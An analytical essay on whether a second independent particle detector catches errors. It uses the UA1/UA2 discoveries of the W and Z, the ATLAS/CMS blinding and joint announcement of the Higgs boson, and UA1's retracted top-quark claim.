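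Money spent on a better detector can also pay for checks. DØ's physicists could reverse the fields of both its magnets, which made positive and negative particles swap paths through the apparatus. This helped them separate a real difference between the numbers of positive and negative muon pairs from one caused by the detector. If the real asymmetry is a and the detector adds d, one setting gives a + d and the other a − d, so the average is a. They found a 3.9 sigma disagreement with theory. CDF could not control such errors in the same way, so the Tevatron's second detector did not help settle the matter, and in 2023 Grannis and Montgomery still described the result as in limbo.

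The remaining alternative is to run one detector for longer, which is enough to expose a statistical fluctuation.

CERN's own plans give little support to the idea that one detector is enough. Its proposed next machine, the Future Circular Collider, would first collide electrons with positrons in a ring about 91 kilometres around. The 2019 design had two crossing points for experiments, and the feasibility study that CERN published in 2025 has four. In December 2025 the group drafting Europe's strategy for particle physics recommended this collider as CERN's next. As a fallback it suggested a cheaper version, and one of the possible savings was to build two detectors instead of four, which would still leave more than one. CERN has not yet had to find the money, however, because its member states are not due to decide on construction until about 2028.

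### Where the views part

The disagreement about catching errors is mostly about what would have happened without the second team. Grannis and Montgomery can point to claims that a rival experiment contradicted. A defender of the single detector can reply that the first team would have found its own mistakes with more data or a harsher review. A list of errors caught cannot settle this unless it also shows which errors would otherwise have survived, and for how long.

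Independence matters most when more data would no longer improve precision much. *A 2nd detector at the Electron-Ion Collider* (Nadel-Turonski, 2026) forecasts that systematic error will limit many EIC measurements once the machine reaches its design luminosity. If one detector measures a quantity with statistical and systematic errors of 1 per cent each, the total error is √(1² + 1²), or 1.4 per cent, because independent errors add as squares. If the same collisions are divided equally between two such detectors and the results are averaged, the statistical error is still 1 per cent. But if the systematic errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, to 0.7 per cent, and the total falls to 1.2 per cent. If the detectors share the same systematic error, the total stays at 1.4 per cent.

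The exchange of methods that Grannis and Montgomery value highly probably makes the two teams' errors more alike. The detectors can also become more alike. Grannis and Montgomery note that this happened to CDF and DØ after their upgrades around 2000, partly because each team had tried to fix its own detector's weaknesses.

The pressure that makes a team finish sooner may also leave it less time to check its work. The ATLAS essay calls the race with CMS healthy but the pressure after 2012 too high. Someone who wants rivalry to produce quick results might therefore set different rules for the two teams than someone who wants it to produce correct ones.

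How much a second team takes away from the first depends heavily on what they have to share. Nadel-Turonski argues that a second EIC detector would add little to the cost of running the facility and that construction is a one-time expense. This argument leaves out the collisions that the first detector would lose. CMS reduces the number of collisions in ATLAS by roughly 9 per cent, whereas an equal split at the EIC would reduce ePIC's by up to half.

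## Whether UA2 checked UA1 in the discovery of the W and Z

The 1983 discoveries of the W and Z were an early test of whether a second detector works as a check. UA1 and UA2 searched for the two particles in the same months, and some people at CERN already thought that Carlo Rubbia, who led UA1, tended to claim results too early. His claims about the W and Z were correct, so UA2 had no error to catch. The remaining questions are whether UA2 could have caught one and whether CERN would have waited for its result.

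### What a W and a Z look like in a detector

About 70 per cent of Ws decay into quarks, which produce two jets. Ordinary collisions produce so many pairs of jets that they swamp the ones from Ws. Both teams therefore looked for the decay into an electron and a neutrino, although *Intermediate Vector Bosons* (Brianti and Gabathuler, 1983) puts its probability at only 8 per cent.

The neutrino shows up as missing energy. A team can measure this only perpendicular to the beam, because many particles from every collision escape down the beam pipe and carry away an unknown amount of energy.

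If a W at rest decays into an electron and a neutrino, each carries energy equal to half the W's mass, or about 40 GeV. The electron's momentum across the beam is 40 sin θ GeV, where θ is its angle to the beam. Because sin θ hardly changes near 90 degrees, many electrons have a momentum across the beam just below 40 GeV. If electrons came out equally in all directions, half would have more than 35 GeV. Jets mistaken for electrons, by contrast, become steadily rarer as the energy rises. A team that has found Ws should therefore see isolated electrons bunched just below 40 GeV, each with a similar amount of energy missing on the opposite side.

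A Z is easier to recognise than a W. It can decay into an electron and a positron (the electron's antiparticle) or into two muons, and nothing escapes, so the team can calculate a mass for every event. The formula is the one that gives the mass of a Higgs boson from two photons. An electron and a positron of 46 GeV each, flying apart back to back, give 92 GeV. But theorists expected Z decays into an electron and a positron to turn up only about a tenth as often as W decays into an electron and a neutrino.

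### Ten candidates in January 1983

The Ws came from a single run at the end of 1982. According to CERN Courier's *Finding the W and Z* (2013), which reprints an earlier account from the magazine, an accident to UA1 had forced CERN to fit the year's collisions between October and December. The operators raised the collision rate to ten times the previous year's.

UA1 saw about a billion collisions and recorded just under a million. The team narrowed these to 2,125 events with an energetic charged track, then searched those in two ways (Arnison, Astbury and colleagues, 1983, *Experimental observation of isolated large transverse energy electrons with associated missing energy*).

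The first search selected clean, isolated electrons without using missing energy. It left 39 events, which physicists examined one by one on a graphics terminal. Thirty-four had jets or other signs of an ordinary collision. The other five had no jets, and in each the missing energy roughly matched the electron's. A similar search in the end sections of the detector added a sixth, weaker event, with missing energy of 10.9 ± 4.0 GeV. The second search started from the missing energy and found the same five events in the central part. Denegri calls UA1's ability to find them by two largely independent methods the key to its success.

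The two searches provided a check within one collaboration, and a defender of the single detector could fairly cite it. But both used the same tracker, calorimeters and 2,125 events, so a fault in the apparatus could have misled both.

UA2 had no magnetic field in its central region, so it could not identify electrons as UA1 did, by comparing a particle's momentum with its energy. Banner, Battiston and colleagues (1983) explain in *Observation of single isolated electrons of high transverse momentum* that the team looked for a track that started a shower of particles in a thin layer of tungsten and then deposited its energy in a few neighbouring cells. They compared the pattern with that of electrons fired at the calorimeter in a test beam. From 363 energy deposits above 15 GeV, they selected three electrons. Physicists also looked through all 363 by eye and picked the same three. The forward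 detectors supplied another three electrons, and requiring missing energy reduced the six to four, about the number the team had expected.

Rubbia and Pierre Darriulat, UA2's spokesperson, presented the events at a workshop in Rome on 12–14 January 1983. Neither talk's title mentioned the W, and Wulz, who worked on UA1, thinks the titles were deliberately cryptic. Rubbia presented UA1's six candidates at a CERN seminar on Thursday 20 January, and Luigi Di Lella presented UA2's four the next day. CERN Courier describes both presentations as tentative. Rubbia became convinced over the weekend, and UA1's paper reached *Physics Letters* on Sunday.

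CERN announced the discovery at a press conference on 25 January. CERN's timeline, *The discovery of a W particle*, records that the UA2 team "reserves judgment at this stage" and that further analysis soon convinced the team. UA2's paper reached the journal on 15 February, 23 days after UA1's.

The two teams' first estimates of the W's mass agreed well. UA1 found 81 ± 5 GeV and UA2 found 80 +10/−6 GeV. The theory predicted 82 ± 2.4 GeV.

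### The Z and UA2's decision to wait

UA2 may have detected the first Z. In the 1982 run it recorded an event with one unmistakable electron and a second particle it could not identify with confidence. Di Lella remembers the second particle as a shower with many tracks. Darriulat explains in his chapter of *Prestigious Discoveries at CERN* (2003) that the particle had hit a coil of one of the detector's magnets.

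Darriulat showed the event in Rome. Jack Steinberger, a senior physicist at CERN, urged Di Lella to publish it immediately, but UA2 decided to wait for an event in which both electrons were clear.

The decision looks sound even without hindsight. Brianti and Gabathuler estimated that a detector needed almost twice the data of the 1982 run to have an even chance of seeing one such Z. By that estimate, the run had about a one in three chance of producing any. So the event was plausible, but a single flawed example could not form a bump in the mass distribution. The next run was due in April and eventually supplied more than five times as much data.

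UA1 went public sooner. On 4 May its physicists found a candidate Z in collisions recorded on 30 April, and Herwig Schopper, CERN's director-general, described it at a meeting in San Remo the next day. Di Lella points out that this event had the same flaw as UA2's, since only one of its two electrons passed every test. UA1 found three more during May. CERN Courier dates the press announcement to 1 June, but a 2003 CERN press release gives 27 May. Darriulat reported in July that UA2 had at least four good Zs.

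The two teams' first published results compare as follows. Where a mass has two uncertainties, the first is mainly statistical and the second comes from calibrating the energy scale.

| | UA1 | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| W candidates | 6 | 4 |
| W mass (GeV) | 81 ± 5 | 80 +10 −6 |
| W paper published | 24 February 1983 | 17 March 1983 |
| Z candidates | 4 electron pairs and 1 muon pair | 8 electron pairs |
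| Z mass (GeV) | 95.2 ± 2.5 ± 3.0 | 91.9 ± 1.3 ± 1.4 |
| Z paper published | 7 July 1983 | 15 September 1983 |

UA2's eight events included the one from 1982. Both electrons passed the strictest tests in only three of the eight, so UA2's published sample was less pure than one might expect from its reputation for caution. But all eight events gave masses near 90 GeV, which would be unlikely for background events.

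Participants disagree about how long UA2 held back. Di Lella remembers its Z paper appearing a month after UA1's, while Darriulat puts the delay at nearly two months. UA1's paper, *Experimental observation of lepton pairs of invariant mass around 95 GeV/c2* (Arnison, Astbury and colleagues, 1983), came out on 7 July. The journal received UA2's paper on 11 August and published it on 15 September. The ten weeks between the two publications were longer than either man remembers, though Di Lella's month roughly matches the five weeks between UA1's publication and UA2's submission.

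Darriulat is proud of the delay. He writes that people pressed UA2 to publish faster than the team thought right, and that it almost overreacted. He thought it was important to behave as if UA2 were the only experiment. This is a good rule for a team meant to check another, because UA2's agreement with UA1 would have been weaker evidence if UA2 had lowered its standards to keep up.

There was no obvious scientific reason for the hurry. No other laboratory could make a W or a Z at the time, and Fermilab's collider did not start until 1987. But public interest was intense. According to Di Lella and Rubbia, the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, had asked Schopper to tell her about the discovery before he told the public.

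### Distrust, or a friendly contest

In *Distrust and Discovery* (2001), the historian John Krige writes that CERN's managers distrusted Rubbia and wanted an independent team to repeat his measurements. Krige had arrived at CERN in autumn 1982 and, according to Crease's *CERN, the US and the W* (2004), was in the auditorium for Rubbia's seminar. *Maintaining the Balance between Unity and Disunity*, an essay on how CERN holds its rival groups together, quotes Krige's description of Rubbia as brilliant but "notorious for jumping to premature conclusions". Darriulat was known for patience and caution.

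Krige thinks Schopper used this contrast on 25 January. CERN's *Golden Jubilee photos* identifies the five men at the table for the announcement of UA1's result as Rubbia, Schopper, Darriulat, the research director Erwin Gabathuler and Simon van der Meer, whose method of concentrating antiprotons had made the collider possible. Krige argues that Schopper put Darriulat there to reassure people who doubted UA1, and that Darriulat, out of loyalty to CERN, helped promote a claim "that he was not fully convinced of himself". If so, UA2 lent its credibility to the discovery before it had finished checking.

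Schopper had a strong motive to present a firm result. Krige told Crease that the discovery of the W was a turning point for CERN's reputation in the United States and for the confidence of the people who raised its funds. After CERN discovered the Z, a *New York Times* headline read "Europe 3, U.S. Not Even Z-Zero".

The two UA2 leaders remember a happier contest. Di Lella says UA2 never discussed priority, because everyone knew Rubbia had made the project possible. Darriulat calls the competition a kind of game. He had worked in Rubbia's group for about six years and admired him, though he and his colleagues enjoyed the rare occasions when they could show that Rubbia was wrong. Many members of each team had friends in the other, and Darriulat credits senior physicists on both sides with keeping relations good.

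These accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because Krige is mainly concerned with what the managers wanted, and Darriulat and Di Lella with how the physicists treated each other. The managers could have distrusted Rubbia even if his rivals liked him. Darriulat also supplies some of the best evidence for Krige's account. On the day of Rubbia's seminar, Darriulat found a note on his desk from one of CERN's research directors, asking him to come and say beforehand if UA2 was going to contradict anything in Rubbia's talk. Darriulat took this as a warning not to spoil UA1's result, and found it insulting.

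The director may simply have wanted to know whether the second team disagreed before he publicised the discovery, which was reasonable. But he asked to hear only about contradictions, and in private, so the first person to hear of one would have been a manager with a strong interest in the discovery being true. Nothing suggests that he would have suppressed it, and UA2 gave its seminar as planned.

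The accounts conflict over what Darriulat believed on 25 January. Twenty years later he wrote that UA2 had no reason to doubt that its events were Ws and Zs. Di Lella likewise recalls that nobody could think of anything else that would produce them. But both men wrote long after the W was certain, and according to CERN Courier, UA2 became convinced only after further analysis, which favours Krige's account. Still, a physicist can privately expect a result to hold up and refuse to announce it until he has finished the checks. Darriulat describes almost exactly that attitude, which would have looked like doubt to anyone watching.

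On either account, UA2 had no power to delay the announcement. CERN called the press conference while UA2 was still reserving judgement, and it announced the Z before UA2 had reported its own sample. UA2 could only agree or disagree afterwards, or in public at about the same time. The case therefore gives little support to the idea that a second team will stop a laboratory from announcing too early.

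### What UA2's agreement was worth

If UA1 had been wrong about the W, UA2 could probably have shown it. UA2 expected about four events if the W was real, and the Poisson probability of seeing none was then e⁻⁴, or 1.8 per cent. If UA1's six events had come from a fault in its apparatus, UA2 would most likely have found none or nearly none. Di Lella would have had to report this to a packed auditorium one day after Rubbia's talk, sooner than most major discoveries are checked.

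The evidence UA2 did find was modest by later standards. Banner and colleagues estimated that background would contribute fewer than 0.2 events above 25 GeV to their three central electrons. If all three were above that energy and the background was as high as 0.2, background alone would produce three or more such electrons about once in 870 searches. That is slightly over three sigma, well short of today's threshold for a discovery. The missing energy and the forward detectors strengthened the case. But with so few events, nobody could say much about the particle beyond its approximate mass.

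UA2's different apparatus mattered more. A jet that passed for an electron in UA1's tracker and large calorimeter sections would not necessarily have done so in UA2's tungsten layer and small cells. But the two teams shared one source of error, because both knew from theory what a W should look like and chose their events accordingly. That is a sensible way to find a W, but it makes their agreement less convincing.

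The prediction also left less doubt for UA2 to remove, because UA1 had found about the predicted number of events at about the predicted mass. Someone who already thought the discovery was very likely real could become only a little more confident after seeing UA2's result.

Without UA2, the remaining doubt about the W would probably have lasted about six months. By the end of the 1983 run in July, UA1 had 52 Ws that decayed into electrons. It had also found Ws that decayed into muons, which it identified with separate chambers outside the magnet, so a fault in its electron measurements could not have explained all its results. The electrons tended to follow the proton beam and the positrons the antiproton beam, as the theory of the weak force requires. UA2 could have tested this only towards the ends of its detector, where it had magnets. A longer run with UA1 alone would therefore have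 settled the question of the W almost as well as a second detector, though later.

UA2 contributed more to measuring the masses. By the end of 1985, UA1 had collected enough data to reduce the statistical error on its Z mass from 2.5 GeV to 1.0 GeV, but the error from its energy scale was still about 3 GeV. UA2's smaller, modular calorimeter was easier to recalibrate with electrons of known energy, which Di Lella and Rubbia give as the reason for UA2's smaller systematic error.

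| Mass from data up to 1985 (GeV) | UA1 | UA2 | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 82.7 ± 1.0 ± 2.7 | 80.2 ± 0.8 ± 1.3 | about 80.4 |
| Z | 93.1 ± 1.0 ± 3.1 | 91.5 ± 1.2 ± 1.7 | about 91.2 |

UA1's measured masses for the W and Z were both 2 to 3 per cent too high, as a small error in a single energy scale would produce. UA1 had allowed for an error of that size, so its results were not wrong, but recording more collisions would not have made them more accurate. UA2, which cost a third as much, got closer to the true masses because its builders had made different choices.

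UA2 had also helped establish the evidence for jets before the W search began. In the first physics run in late 1981, UA1's physicists concentrated on their tracker and, as Denegri admits, paid too little attention to their calorimeters. UA2 relied on its calorimeter and presented much clearer evidence of jets at a conference in Paris in summer 1982. Both teams later identified jets from energy in the calorimeters. UA2 had tried a method that UA1 neglected, which is a small example of the benefit Grannis and Montgomery value most in having a second group.

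Agreement between the two detectors could also mislead. Brianti and Gabathuler noted in October 1983 that each team had a Z event with an energetic photon close to one of the electrons. Such an event was unlikely in either sample, so finding one in both looked like a possible sign of something new. They asked for more data. By 1985 the teams had dozens of Zs, and Di Lella and Rubbia report that the particle's properties matched the standard theory. The photons were apparently a coincidence, which only more data could have revealed.

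The discovery of the W and Z therefore only partly supports the first view. UA2 was independent enough to expose a serious mistake, and quick enough for its results to be useful, but UA1 had not made one. A claim that was false, or that theorists had not predicted, would be a harder test. UA1 later made such claims when it reported a top quark and unexplained single jets.

### Who got the credit

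The 1984 Nobel Prize in Physics went to Rubbia and van der Meer for their contributions to "the large project" that led to the discovery, so the committee rewarded the accelerator at least as much as the detectors. Both winners had co-authored UA1's W paper, and nobody from UA2 shared the prize.

Darriulat thought this was right. He believed the great achievement was producing the particles, and that other experiments would have detected them just as well if UA1 and UA2 had not existed. He also thought it impossible to single out a few members of UA2 for the team's success.

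That attitude probably made it easier for UA2 to wait. Its members did not believe that a Nobel Prize depended on publishing the Z first, so they thought they would lose little by being second. If they had believed it, they would have found Steinberger's advice much harder to refuse.

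## How ATLAS and CMS were kept apart before the Higgs announcement

UA2's physicists were willing to wait in 1983 partly because they thought they would lose little by coming second. In 2012 the leaders of ATLAS, CMS and CERN arranged the Higgs announcement so that neither team would come second. Each team settled its method before looking at the decisive data, neither officially learned the other's result beforehand, and both announced on the same morning.

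### The hints of 2011

The two teams had been less careful a year earlier. In July 2011, just before a conference in Grenoble, the coordinators of the two Higgs searches met in a CERN cafeteria and showed each other their results. Each team had found slightly more pairs of W bosons than expected, which might have come from a Higgs boson of about 140 GeV. CERN's *From Despair to Discovery*, an essay from inside CMS, puts the excess at about two sigma in CMS and slightly more in ATLAS. *Chasing the Higgs* quotes Bill Murray of ATLAS as saying that everything seemed to be "looking good".

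Together, two independent two-sigma excesses amount to about 2.8 sigma, close to the threshold for evidence. Other physicists and the press urged the teams to combine their results, but the teams refused, with support from Rolf Heuer, CERN's director-general. A month later, with more data, the excess had shrunk in both detectors. It was probably a fluctuation, and comparing the two results had made it look more convincing.

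The hints near 125 GeV came from the full 2011 data. At a CERN seminar on 13 December 2011, ATLAS reported an excess at about 126 GeV and CMS reported one at about 124 GeV. Fabiola Gianotti and Joe Incandela, who led ATLAS and CMS respectively at the time of the discovery, give the local significance as between 2.6 and 3.6 sigma (*Higgs10*, 2022). Allowing for the look-elsewhere effect, which local significance ignores, reduced the significance to 2.5 sigma for ATLAS and 1.9 for CMS.

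The teams did not combine these results, but according to the CMS essay some people in the audience did. For two equally sensitive experiments, the joint significance is roughly (3.6 + 2.6)/√2, or 4.4 sigma. This estimate ignores the look-elsewhere effect and the 2 GeV gap between the two masses.

The individual figures were not very stable either. By the time the teams refined and published their 2011 results, ATLAS's excess had fallen from 3.6 to 2.9 sigma and CMS's had risen from 2.6 to 3.1. Chance is about twelve times as likely to produce an excess of at least 2.9 sigma as one of at least 3.6.

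The two collaborations had already agreed that they would pool their data to rule out possible masses for the Higgs, but that each would have to reach five sigma by itself before anyone announced a new particle. With two equal detectors, this takes about twice as much data as reaching five sigma jointly. The rule meant that each result could stand alone and serve as a check on the other.

### Fixing the analysis before looking

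Incandela was far from convinced in December. He said in Symmetry's *When was the Higgs actually discovered?* that a tiny mistake or an unlucky distribution of background events could look like a new particle. He and his colleagues decided that CMS would cover the interesting part of its new data with simulated events and develop its methods without seeing the real data there.

In the search for photon pairs, for example, the analysts had to decide which photons to accept, how to sort the pairs into classes and what curve to fit to the background. They could tune these choices on simulated Higgs decays. They checked the energy measurements using Z bosons that had decayed into two electrons, because physicists already knew the Z's mass and electrons behave much like photons in the calorimeter. The analysts uncovered the hidden data and ran their programs on it only after the collaboration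 had formally approved the method. CMS had followed similar but less formal procedures in 2011, according to its discovery paper, *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV* (2012).

ATLAS's discovery paper, *Observation of a New Particle in the Search for the Standard Model Higgs Boson* (2012), describes a slightly different approach. The team froze its two-photon and four-lepton (electron or muon) analyses before looking at the 2012 data. The search for W pairs needed more care because neutrinos escape the detector, so the signal doesn't form a narrow bump and the result depends on predicting the background correctly. ATLAS therefore did not look at the signal region until its predictions agreed with the data in samples where it expected almost no Higgs bosons. In one such check, it predicted 216 events with two leptons of the same charge, with an uncertainty of about 43, and found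 182.

It is not entirely clear when ATLAS first looked at the 2012 data. Scientific American's *The Last Days of the Hunt for the Higgs Boson* reports that physicists on both experiments had agreed to stay blind until mid-June, but Gianotti and Incandela recall that ATLAS was already seeing an excess of photon pairs by then. If ATLAS had already fixed its analysis method, looking early did less harm than it would have in 2011, though a promising excess can still tempt people to revisit a decision.

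CMS analysed its photon pairs in three ways. The main analysis gave a significance of 4.1 sigma, a version with a different model of the background gave 4.6, and a simpler selection gave 3.7. A chance fluctuation in the background is about fifty times less likely to reach 4.6 sigma than 3.7. A team that chose its main analysis after seeing all three results could have picked the strongest. CMS reported 4.1 as its result and published the other two as checks.

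CMS unblinded its data in mid-June and found a signal of about four sigma in photon pairs and three sigma in four leptons. *Unblinding the Higgs*, a blog post about a video of the team's internal talks, dates the first talk to 15 June. At that point ATLAS had an excess of photon pairs at the same mass as in 2011 but was only just finding its first four-lepton candidates.

The shortage could have been due to chance. ATLAS expected only about five Higgs decays into four leptons from both years together, roughly three of them from the 2012 data. Even if the Higgs boson existed, the chance of seeing none in half of the 2012 data would be e⁻¹·⁶, or 20 per cent.

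Gianotti and Incandela had decided not to tell Heuer until they saw a signal in both photons and leptons. In mid-June they went to see him.

### Who knew the results

After CMS unblinded its data, its physicists spent nearly three more weeks checking a result they had already seen. Blinding could no longer keep their expectations from influencing those checks, and people often look harder for mistakes when a result seems wrong than when it seems right. During those weeks, the independence of ATLAS and CMS depended on the teams keeping their results secret from each other.

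Gianotti and Incandela told each other their results almost daily but did not pass on what they heard to their collaborations. By their account, they and Heuer were the only people who knew both teams' results. They wanted to prevent leaks, to stop the teams influencing each other and to keep emotion out of the work. Incandela told CMS to work independently and not to worry about what ATLAS was seeing. Andrew Hard, a graduate student on ATLAS's two-photon search, saw his group's result pass the discovery threshold at the end of June without knowing whether CMS had the same bump.

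Symmetry describes a slightly larger circle of the two spokespersons and "a handful" of senior CERN managers, who met regularly to discuss the results. The two accounts are compatible if the other managers heard only part of the results, but neither source explains the difference. The difference matters less for the independence of the analyses, since neither account includes ordinary analysts in the circle, than for the pressure to announce, because CERN's managers had a strong interest in a discovery.

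If ATLAS's physicists had learned in mid-June that CMS had a three-sigma excess in the four-lepton channel, they would have had reason to suspect their own event selection and perhaps to loosen it. If more candidates had then appeared, they would have had reason to stop checking. The two results might have agreed partly because ATLAS had used CMS's result as a guide.

The secrecy had limits. Everyone had known since December that both teams had hints near 125 GeV, so each knew where the other was looking. Symmetry's *Higgs-like particle* reports that the physicists mixed too much in the final days for the results to stay strictly confidential. The two people who compared the results also led the teams, so each supervised the last checks knowing what the other team had found. A stricter arrangement would have left the comparison to people outside both collaborations.

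Even so, CERN was stricter than in 2011, when the search coordinators compared results in July and groups of physicists from both teams previewed each other's results two days before the December seminar.

### One seminar and one journal issue

Both teams had expected to present their results at a conference in Melbourne in early July. In the week of 18 June, CERN's Council decided that they should report at CERN first, whatever their results. CERN chose 4 July, the latest date that would let both spokespersons reach Melbourne in time for the main sessions. Because the date depended on the conference schedule, neither team could gain by being ready early.

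Incandela spoke first. At 9.35 a.m. he showed a slide in which photon pairs and four leptons together reached five sigma, according to CERN Courier's *Inside story* (2012). For a short time the Associated Press had only one team's discovery to report. During the morning it updated its story, *CERN physicists report strong evidence of Higgs boson* (2012), to include Gianotti's talk and Heuer's verdict that "we have a discovery". In its official statement, CERN presented the two results together and called both preliminary.

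The papers also came out together. *Physics Letters B* received both on 31 July and accepted both on 11 August. ATLAS's went online on 14 August and CMS's four days later. The journal printed them one after the other, ATLAS's first, in its 17 September issue. In 1983, by contrast, UA2 published its Z paper ten weeks after UA1's.

When both teams will announce on the same day, a team with four sigma can use the remaining time for checks instead of publishing early to get the credit before its rival reaches five. But a common date can come too soon. ATLAS had not finished its 2012 search for W pairs by 4 July and had to leave it out. It reported about five sigma that day and 5.9 in the paper, which included the W pairs.

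The arrangement removed the race between the teams only at the end. Overbye reports that during 2011 each team wanted to be first "if only by a hair", and feared both missing a real signal and claiming a false one. Vivek Sharma, who coordinated the CMS search, once rushed back from his daughter's birthday because of a rumour that ATLAS had won. The 2013 Nobel Prize in Physics went to two theorists, François Englert and Peter Higgs, and the citation credited both ATLAS and CMS with confirming their theory.

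### The two results

The two papers report the results below. Significances are local and in sigma, and the figures in brackets are the significances each team expected from a Standard Model Higgs boson.

| | ATLAS | CMS |
|---|---|---|
| Mass (GeV), with statistical and systematic errors | 126.0 ± 0.4 ± 0.4 | 125.3 ± 0.4 ± 0.5 |
| All channels | 5.9 (4.9) | 5.0 (5.8) |
| Two photons | 4.5 (2.5) | 4.1 (2.8) |
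| Four leptons | 3.6 (2.7) | 3.2 (3.8) |
| Two W bosons | 2.8 (2.3) | 1.6 (2.4) |
| 2011 data only | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 2012 data only | 4.9 | 3.8 |

The masses differ by 0.7 GeV. Adding the four errors in quadrature gives an uncertainty of about 0.9 GeV on the difference, so the measurements agree well.

CMS also searched for decays into bottom quarks and into taus, which are particles like the electron but heavier. CMS expected these channels to raise its combined significance from 5.2 to 5.8 sigma. The observed significance instead fell from 5.1 to 5.0, because the tau search found no excess. CMS still included both channels, though a team choosing its channels after seeing the results might have left them out.

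Both teams found more photon pairs than the theory predicted. ATLAS measured 1.8 ± 0.5 times the expected rate and CMS measured 1.6 ± 0.4, so each was about one and a half standard deviations too high. The combined excess was about 2.2 standard deviations, enough to make people wonder about new physics. But when the teams later combined their full data from the LHC's first run, the particle's properties matched the standard theory. As with the W pairs in 2011, both detectors had shown an effect that more data did not support.

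### How it differed from 1983

In an ATLAS essay that CERN published in 2022, a physicist who also remembers the rivalry between UA1 and UA2 finds a "stark contrast" between the two periods. By 2012, blinding and internal review made it difficult to publish an important result within days. In 1983, UA1 submitted its W paper three days after Rubbia's seminar, and Schopper described the first candidate Z the day after UA1's physicists found it. In 2012, CMS waited 19 days between its internal meeting of 15 June and the public seminar, and another 27 days before submitting its paper.

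The comparison is a little unfair to UA1. It had only six candidate Ws, with very little background, and physicists could examine each one on a screen. In the Higgs search, ATLAS selected about 59,000 photon pairs and expected fewer than 200 to come from Higgs bosons. A small change in the selection could affect the result without anyone noticing, so fixing the selection beforehand was more important than it had been for UA1.

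In 2011, small groups enlarged a fluctuation by adjusting their selections, which shows that the danger was real. The experiments were becoming sensitive enough that a real Higgs boson would be expected to produce a signal of about three sigma, so a small adjustment could have turned a hint into evidence. The essay's author adds that ATLAS's managers felt the tension too. The author judges that the collaboration contained these episodes without much trouble, but an outsider cannot easily check this because the essay describes none of them in detail.

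The essay suggests these procedures were perhaps the main reason the discovery went so smoothly. That weakens its case for two detectors, because a single collaboration could have used the same procedures.

### What one team could have done alone

A single team could also have repeated its own result, which is good protection against a statistical fluctuation. The 2011 data suggested where to look, and the 2012 data came from different collisions, so a team could use them to check what it had seen in 2011. ATLAS found an excess of 4.9 sigma in the 2012 data alone.

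Even a single detector gives some protection against systematic error, because it measures different particles with different instruments. A fault in ATLAS's calorimeter could have distorted its photon energies, but was unlikely to produce a matching excess of events with four muons, which ATLAS measured with its tracker and outer chambers. ATLAS found six such events near 125 GeV, where it expected 1.25 from background. By the Poisson formula, background alone would produce six or more about once in 540 searches. The spokespersons' rule requiring both photons and leptons was therefore useful even within one collaboration.

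Secrecy between the teams and the joint announcement mainly dealt with problems that came from having two teams. A laboratory with one detector has no rival result to influence its analysts and less reason to race. These measures were part of what it took to keep the second detector useful, so they should not count as extra benefits of having it.

The second detector also found a bump at the same mass. ATLAS and CMS measured photons with calorimeters of quite different designs, so a fault in one would probably not have appeared in the other. If unrelated errors had produced a false bump in each detector, and each bump could have appeared anywhere between 115 and 130 GeV, the chance of the two landing within 1 GeV of each other would have been about 13 per cent. Blinding made the match more convincing, because neither team could adjust its 2012 selection to move its bump towards the other's.

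ATLAS's bump also helped CMS with the look-elsewhere effect, which is the greater chance of finding a random bump when searching many masses. Correcting for this effect reduced CMS's result from 5.0 sigma to about 4.6, so by a strict standard CMS alone had not quite made a discovery. But physicists don't need the full correction if another detector has already shown them where to expect a bump.

Without ATLAS, CMS would probably have convinced most physicists within a year. Its data roughly doubled by March 2013, which would have quickly removed doubts about chance. Doubts about the apparatus would have lasted longer, because CMS could have answered them only with the agreement among its own channels and a much weaker signal from Fermilab's Tevatron. The combined data from the two Tevatron teams showed an excess of 2.8 sigma at 125 GeV.

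ATLAS and CMS agreed in 2012, so nobody learned what would have happened if they hadn't. If CMS had seen a strong signal and ATLAS had clearly seen nothing, Gianotti, Incandela and Heuer would have known before the seminar and could have postponed the claim. UA2 had no such power in 1983. But the three could also have tried to settle the disagreement in private, under pressure from the Melbourne conference two weeks away and from the many physicists expecting a Higgs boson.

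## How often a second detector has caught a false discovery

ATLAS and CMS agreed about the Higgs boson, but other pairs of detectors have disagreed, and physicists have dropped a fair number of claims as a result. Nobody seems to have counted them all. Many of the cases below come from Grannis and Montgomery, who worked on DØ and were collecting examples to support a view they already held. They leave out UA1's report that it had found the top quark, the best-known false claim from CERN's first pair of detectors.

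### UA1's top quark

By 1984 physicists knew of five kinds of quark. The standard theory arranges quarks in pairs, so they expected a sixth, the top, and experiments had shown it had to be heavier than about 22 GeV. UA1 looked for Ws that decayed into a top quark and a bottom quark. The top would quickly decay into another bottom quark, a neutrino, and an electron or muon, so the detector would record one electron or muon, two jets and some missing energy.

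On 3 July 1984 Michel Della Negra of UA1 presented six such events at a CERN seminar, three with an electron and three with a muon. According to Physics Today's *UA1 at CERN says it has candidates for sixth quark, top* (1984), the team expected background to produce 0.1 electron events and 0.25 muon events. By the Poisson formula, a total background of 0.35 events would produce six or more about once in 500,000 searches, a 4.6 sigma result. The masses also looked right, since everything in an event added up to roughly the mass of a W, and everything except the more energetic jet added up to about 40 GeV. UA1 put the top's mass between 30 and 50 GeV.

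The top quark has a mass of about 173 GeV. A W boson, at 80 GeV, is too light to decay into one, so all six events must have been something else.

*Physics Results of the UA1 Collaboration at the CERN Proton-Antiproton Collider* (Rubbia, 1984) describes several choices that helped the result. The 40 GeV figure depended on which jet the team assigned to the top quark. The less energetic jet gave masses close to 40 GeV, while the other gave a wider spread of higher masses. In three events both choices gave acceptable answers, and in the other three the team preferred the lower mass. The team also discarded a fourth muon event because one of its jets lay close to the beam, as background jets often do. The team had a reason for each choice, but blind analysis was not yet customary, and they had an answer in mind. Physics Today reports that more than a year earlier a sign on Rubbia's door had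 given the top's mass as about 40 GeV.

The larger mistake was underestimating the background. Pairs of bottom or charm quarks can also produce a muon or an electron together with jets. Rubbia called this background negligible, though he added that the team needed more data to confirm its conclusions. The first analysis had omitted several kinds of background and underestimated the bottom and charm pairs by a factor of four. UA1 later repeated the search with about five times as much data and a fuller list of backgrounds, and found no more events than expected from background alone.

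The team's selection had also given the background much the same distribution of masses as a 40 GeV top quark. David Cline of UA1 had called the peaks in those masses the keystone of the case. In *A History of Disasters*, a lecture on false discoveries, Barlow (2025) blames this one on background and "very creative selection cuts". If the true background had been three events, about one search in twelve would have found six or more by chance.

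UA1 published the new analysis in 1988, four years after the seminar. In *25 Years of the Top Quark*, Grannis (2020) gives a different cause for the retraction, that UA1 had underestimated how many W bosons are produced with ordinary jets. Under either explanation, the six events were background that UA1 had failed to predict.

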